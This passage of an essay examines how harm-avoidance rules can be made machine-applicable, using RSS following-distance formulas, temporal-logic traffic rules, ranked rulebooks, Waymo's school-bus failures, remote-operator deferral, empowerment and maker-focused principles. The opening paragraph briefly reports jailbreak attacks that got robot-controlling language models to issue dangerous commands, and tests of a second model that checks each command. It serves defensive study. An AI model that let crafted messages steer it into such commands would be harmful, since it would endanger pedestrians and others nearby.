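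Outsiders can also make a model break its rules. Sermanet and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which attackers used cleverly worded messages to make language models that controlled robots issue dangerous commands, with a success rate of 100 per cent. Sermanet's team responded by having a second model check each command before it reached the robot, much as Arkin's governor checks a proposed attack. They tested this on seven dangerous driving commands, such as one to hit a pedestrian, and the model caught all seven when given any of several constitutions. A model with no constitution also caught all seven when its instructions told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the scene was real. In this small test, the separate check seems to have mattered more than the written rules.

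A second model can only judge what it has evidence about. Sermanet and colleagues left out attacks on robots that had no camera images to rely on. An attacker could tell such a robot to deliver the cake on its back to someone when the package was a bomb. Even if the robot understood the First Law perfectly and intended to obey it, it would have no reason to refuse, just as the murderer's robots in Asimov's novel had none.

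## Can rules be rewritten so that machines can apply them?

Designers can give a language model the rule "do no harm" as it stands, but they cannot be sure what the model will count as harm in a doubtful case. They could instead replace the rule with conditions that a machine can measure, such as a distance, a speed or the hours since a patient's last dose. Road traffic is a good test of this strategy because danger on the road depends largely on speeds and distances, lawmakers have already turned "don't hurt anyone" into many specific duties, and driverless cars have to carry out those duties among human drivers.

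### A safe distance in numbers

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a mathematical model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. One of the model's formulas gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front.

The formula allows for a bad moment, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still speeding up. Let

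- *v* be the speed of the car behind, and *u* the speed of the car in front
- ρ be the response time, which is how long the car behind takes to start braking
- *a* be the most that the car behind might accelerate during that time
- *b* be the least that it will then brake
- *B* be the hardest that the car in front can brake.

During the response time, the car behind travels *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ. It then needs a further (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) to stop. The car in front stops within *u*² / (2*B*). The gap has to cover the difference:

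*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

If the result is negative, any gap is safe. As long as *B* is at least *b*, the gap is smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped, so the cars cannot collide in between.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), the response time is 1 second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres. A driver who keeps the familiar two-second gap leaves only 40 metres. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the car in front can brake twice as hard as the one behind. If both braked at 8 metres per second squared, a gap of about 26 metres would be enough.

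When the gap becomes too small, the car behind must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following these rules never collide in the direction of travel. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the larger promise of RSS, that there would be no accidents if every car obeyed its rules.

Both guarantees depend on the values used in the formula. If the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the last term becomes zero and the safe gap is 81.5 metres. A following car that had left a gap of 56.5 metres and braked at *b* would hit the wreck at about 14 metres a second. On an icy road, it might not even be able to brake at *b*.

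The sensors also have to be accurate. If they measure the front car's speed as 20 metres a second when it is really 18, the gap should be 61.25 metres, and the car behind will be almost five metres too close. If the software never recognises what is in front of the car, as in the Tempe crash, it cannot apply the formula. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, lists an extension that accounts for uncertain perception.

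Some of the numbers are also social choices. *Algorithmic Ethics* points out that RSS tries to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and that the distinction depends on what a particular society accepts. A larger *B* makes the car safer, but it leaves a longer gap for other drivers to cut into.

The choice is harder when a child may run out from behind a parked car. RSS requires caution where visibility is limited, but somebody has to decide how suddenly a child might appear. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within four metres only if it is travelling at about 11 miles an hour or less, and within two metres only if it is travelling at less than 7.

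On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo struck a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The comparison comes from Waymo's own model. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show whether 17 miles an hour was a suitable speed there. Federal investigators are examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

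RSS keeps only part of the First Law. It counts only collisions as harm, and a car that has responded properly is not to blame if another driver causes one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. This restores part of the inaction clause, so the car must again predict the result of each possible manoeuvre.

### Traffic law as logic

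Engineers have written other driving duties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues (2020) did this for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Their rule on following distance looks like this in slightly simplified form, with three seconds as an example of the time allowed:

G(same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] cut-in → safe distance)

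G means "at every moment" and O means "at some point in the past", here within the last three seconds. The rule requires a vehicle to keep a safe distance at every moment from any car ahead in its lane, unless that car has cut in during the last three seconds. "Safe distance" stands for a formula much like the one in RSS.

Without the exception, a careful driver would break the rule whenever somebody cut in. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead while both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, and the earlier values for braking and response still apply. If the car behind brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, after three seconds it will have slowed to 14 metres a second and the gap will have grown to 29 metres. It needs only 22 metres at those speeds, so it has obeyed the rule.

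A computer can check such a rule against recorded positions, or use it to reject a manoeuvre before the car attempts it. But the German statute says only that the gap must "as a rule" be large enough to stop behind a car that brakes suddenly. The phrase allows other exceptions that the formula omits, perhaps when a queue pulls away from a traffic light.

Researchers have formalised traffic rules piecemeal. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes one project that formalised three German overtaking rules and another that set priorities among Queensland's overtaking rules to deal with conflicts. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules in the literature. More recently, researchers have used language models to translate the rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and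 Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists one such tool from 2024. The model then has to interpret the law, but engineers can check and correct its translation before any car uses it.

Henry Prakken, who studies artificial intelligence and law, explained in *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017) why programmers are unlikely to be able to list every exception to traffic rules. He discussed the exceptions, conflicting rules and vague terms in Dutch traffic law, and its reliance on common sense. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. Programmers can represent this with a defeasible rule, which allows exceptions, but only if they think of the exception.

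Dutch law also has a general clause that forbids behavior that causes or could cause danger on the road, or that hinders or could hinder other traffic. It applies even to drivers who have followed every specific rule. Lawmakers kept this clause, which is close to "do no harm", alongside the specific duties to cover cases they had not foreseen. If engineers program only the measurable rules, their car will obey only part of the law.

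### Ranking rules that conflict

Rules may conflict even when a machine can measure how badly an outcome violates each one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the rulebooks they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule gives a number for how badly a possible outcome violates it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a rule with higher priority.

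Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car can get past only by crossing a solid line. The rules appear below in order of priority.

| Rule and its measure | Wait behind the van | Pass with plenty of room | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide (speed of impact) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave 1 metre of space (metres missing) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Do not cross a solid line (metres driven over it) | 0 | 15 | 8 |
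| Do not delay the passenger (seconds) | 600 | 10 | 8 |

The car waits for ten minutes, because no delay can outweigh even one metre over the line. Most human drivers would pass. The designers could fix this by adding a rule against delays of more than two minutes and ranking it above the rule about the line. Waiting would then violate the new rule by 480 seconds, so the car would pass with plenty of room.

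Designers do not have to rank every rule against every other. If they leave two rules unranked, the rulebook may not determine which of two outcomes is better, and the car needs some other way to choose. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. For example, designers can rank two previously unranked rules, or add a new rule below all the others, without reversing any earlier preference.

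A rulebook ranks its rules, so people can see where the rules conflict and how each conflict is resolved. This is an advantage over the First Law, which does not rank the harms it forbids. But the designers have to choose the ranking, and that is a moral decision. They also have to express "do not injure" as a number, such as the speed of impact, and injuries that the number does not reflect will not affect how the car drives.

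### Cars that passed school buses

A school bus in the United States flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Under Texas law, a driver approaching from either direction must stop and wait until the bus moves, its driver waves the car on, or the signals are off. The law makes an exception for roads with separate carriageways.

This law is a rewritten version of "do no harm". Drivers only have to look for the signals, rather than predict whether a child will run into the road. If rewriting a rule were enough to make it easy for a machine to apply, driverless cars should be good at applying this one.

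On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, by ConsumerAffairs, reports Waymo's explanation that neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's angle. If so, perception failed, though a human driver who saw children leaving a school bus would probably have guessed that its signals were on.

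The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents. On 24 November, the head of the agency's defects office told Waymo by email that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company would recall its software but not suspend the service.

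Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received new software in November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo designed the cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August, it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

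In these cases, a car began to apply the right rule and then abandoned it. The failure was one of prediction, because the new method calculated that the car was in the way, and of choice, because the software ranked making room above staying stopped. Waymo's new software reversed that ranking. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo could describe this fault precisely and fix it across its fleet within two weeks, as one would expect when the priority between two rules is explicit, but violations continued. Blad reports that by the end of January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. The faulty release came out in August, so it may not explain all of Atlanta's cases.

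In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Both statements may be true, and the agency has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

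The total number of failures is hard to interpret without a comparison with human drivers. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the fleet met 3,000 a week and stopped correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it would still pass three illegally each week.

None of the explanations on record involves a dispute about what "stop" or "school bus" means. Lawmakers had already settled the interpretation, and the known failures came from the other operations. The feature for making room predated the August release, so the recall also shows that a measurable rule can fail because of a change elsewhere in the software.

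### Asking a person

A machine that is unsure whether a rule applies can ask somebody, but this can go wrong even when it asks at the right moment. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case, one of the later Austin incidents.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided street. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Nobody was hurt.

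The car's uncertainty was useful because it made the car wait and ask a person, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked how the car or a remote worker decided that the car could proceed despite a stopped school bus.

We can estimate when it makes sense to ask. In the earlier example, where the care robot is 16 per cent sure that the woman's reach is dangerous, the expected cost is 16 units if it holds back and 21 if it takes the bottle. A remote nurse could look through the robot's camera instead. If the delay costs 2 units and the nurse is wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction, the expected cost of asking is

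2 + 0.05 × (16 + 21) = 3.85

The robot should ask. If it is only 1 per cent sure, the expected loss is 1 unit for holding back and about 3.3 for asking, so it should leave her alone. The robot's probability estimates also have to be reliable, because a badly calibrated robot might report 1 per cent when the real figure is 16. It would then not ask, and the nurse would have no chance to correct it.

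A stopped car can usually wait for an answer, but the bedside robot may have only five seconds. If a nurse takes ten seconds to reply, the robot needs its own rule for what to do until then. It could gently hold the bottle while it waits, but this might frighten the woman or make her swallow the tablets at once.

Frequent questions also burden the person who answers them. The detector in the earlier example raises about 86 alarms a year for each patient. A remote service with 1,000 patients would receive about 236 calls a day, or one every six minutes, and 84 per cent would be false alarms. A tired nurse who answered "harmless" every time would miss every overdose, despite being right on most calls.

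One way to limit the damage from a wrong answer is to let answers make the machine more careful but never less careful. A car could stay stopped unless its software and the remote worker both reported that the signals were off. If each wrongly reported this in 5 per cent of cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25 per cent. The car would also block the road more often, because a mistake by either one could keep it stopped after the signals were off. That delay seems justified for a bus full of children, but the same policy would be harder to defend for a robot that withheld a patient's medicine until everyone agreed.

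The First Law makes the robot responsible for preventing the harm. A robot that defers only has to recognise when it is uncertain and ask a person in time, and that person is responsible for the rest. The robot can therefore follow its instructions perfectly and still let the woman come to harm because the nurse was slow or mistaken.

### Keeping people's options open

Traffic rules work only on roads, and a remote nurse needs a question to answer. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed a measure that a robot could use anywhere without understanding human language. Empowerment is the greatest amount of influence that an agent's actions could have on what it will later sense. In symbols, for an agent in situation *s*,

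E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

*A* is the actions the agent chooses over some period, *S*′ is what its senses register at the end, and I is their mutual information, the amount of information, in bits, that each provides about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Suppose the woman in the bedroom could reach eight different situations in the next minute, such as sitting in the kitchen or talking on the telephone. Her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the robot locks the bedroom door and leaves her only four, her empowerment falls to 2 bits. If she is unconscious after an overdose, it is zero because she can't affect what happens next.

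Unreliable results also reduce empowerment. A bell that rings when she presses it and stays silent when she doesn't gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If the bell does the opposite one time in ten, it gives her about 0.53 bits, and if it rings at random, it gives her none.

Salge and Polani use three versions of the measure, each with an aim similar to one of Asimov's laws. For the First Law, the robot protects the human's empowerment. For the Second, they measure how much the human's actions can influence what the robot later senses, because a robot that responds to people gives them more influence over it. For the Third, the robot protects its own empowerment. They present simple simulated scenarios as a proof of principle.

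The measure gives a robot a reason not to lock its owner indoors, but it can also produce strange results. A sleeping owner can influence very little over the next few minutes, so the robot might try to keep her awake. Moderate pain may leave her able to do almost everything she could before, so the robot would have little reason to bring her a painkiller. A burglar in the house would also have empowerment, and the measure alone gives the robot no reason to favor the owner's.

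The result can also depend on how far ahead the robot looks. Taking the bottle would leave the woman with fewer options over the next minute, but an overdose would remove most of her options over the next day. The robot therefore has to look far enough ahead to account for an overdose, which again means considering a vast number of possible plans. It also needs a good model of what she can do and sense.

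A rule based on empowerment therefore measures lost influence instead of harm. The two often go together, since death and serious injury involve both. But the rule no longer includes what the woman wants, or how she feels unless her feelings change what she can do.

### Rules for the people who build robots

The remaining approach is to give the rules to people. Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed this in *Beyond Asimov* (2009), which replaced Asimov's laws with three new ones. The first bars people from deploying a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. The third requires it to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to others.

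Murphy and Woods's first law avoids most of the difficulties of perception and prediction, because engineers can take months to examine evidence that a robot would have to assess in seconds. Their third law requires a smooth transfer of control, which Asimov's laws do not mention. In the Tempe crash, the car left the operator almost no time to take over. A maker who followed the third law would have to plan for that transfer before putting the car on the road.

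In 2010, two British research councils took the idea further by bringing together a group of experts, including Alan Winfield of the Bristol experiments. The group wrote five *Principles of Robotics*, which treat robots as tools and products. People should not design robots mainly to kill or harm, except in the interests of national security. Humans are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law. Makers should ensure that robots are safe and secure, and should not design them to deceive vulnerable users. It should be clear who is legally responsible for each robot.

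The Waymo case shows how such rules can work. NHTSA asked the company for records, monitored the recall and then questioned whether the remedy had worked. It did not need to decide what the cars knew or intended. If Waymo had failed to answer the agency's questions properly, it could have faced fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A company can respond to such a threat by changing its software or withdrawing its cars.

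China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that people must be able to supervise robots effectively, intervene in their decisions and stop them. Developers of highly autonomous robots that keep learning must define the limits of the machine's authority and the points at which a human has to confirm a decision. Developers of robots that serve old people, children or people with disabilities must carry out a special risk assessment and guard against excessive dependence and emotional manipulation.

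The guidelines also make humans ultimately responsible for a robot's design, development and deployment, according to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. When several organisations work on a robot, they must make clear who is responsible for what. A major update, a new function or a new use requires another risk assessment. A similar requirement might have helped before Waymo's August release, but only if the assessment had covered school buses.

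Two days later, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, the standard would require a robot to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on, and would require its user to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance.

Rules for makers also contain many vague words. "Effective" supervision, "excessive" dependence and "intimate" contact all have borderline cases. The people who apply these words usually have time to consult each other, but a robot at the bedside does not.

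The rules for makers don't settle what the robot should do at nine o'clock. A manufacturer could decide, after the required assessment, that a nurse must confirm before the robot takes anything from a patient's hand. If the woman swallows her second dose before the nurse replies, the robot has followed its program and the manufacturer may have followed the guidelines. Her daughter would at least know whom to ask why the robot had to wait.
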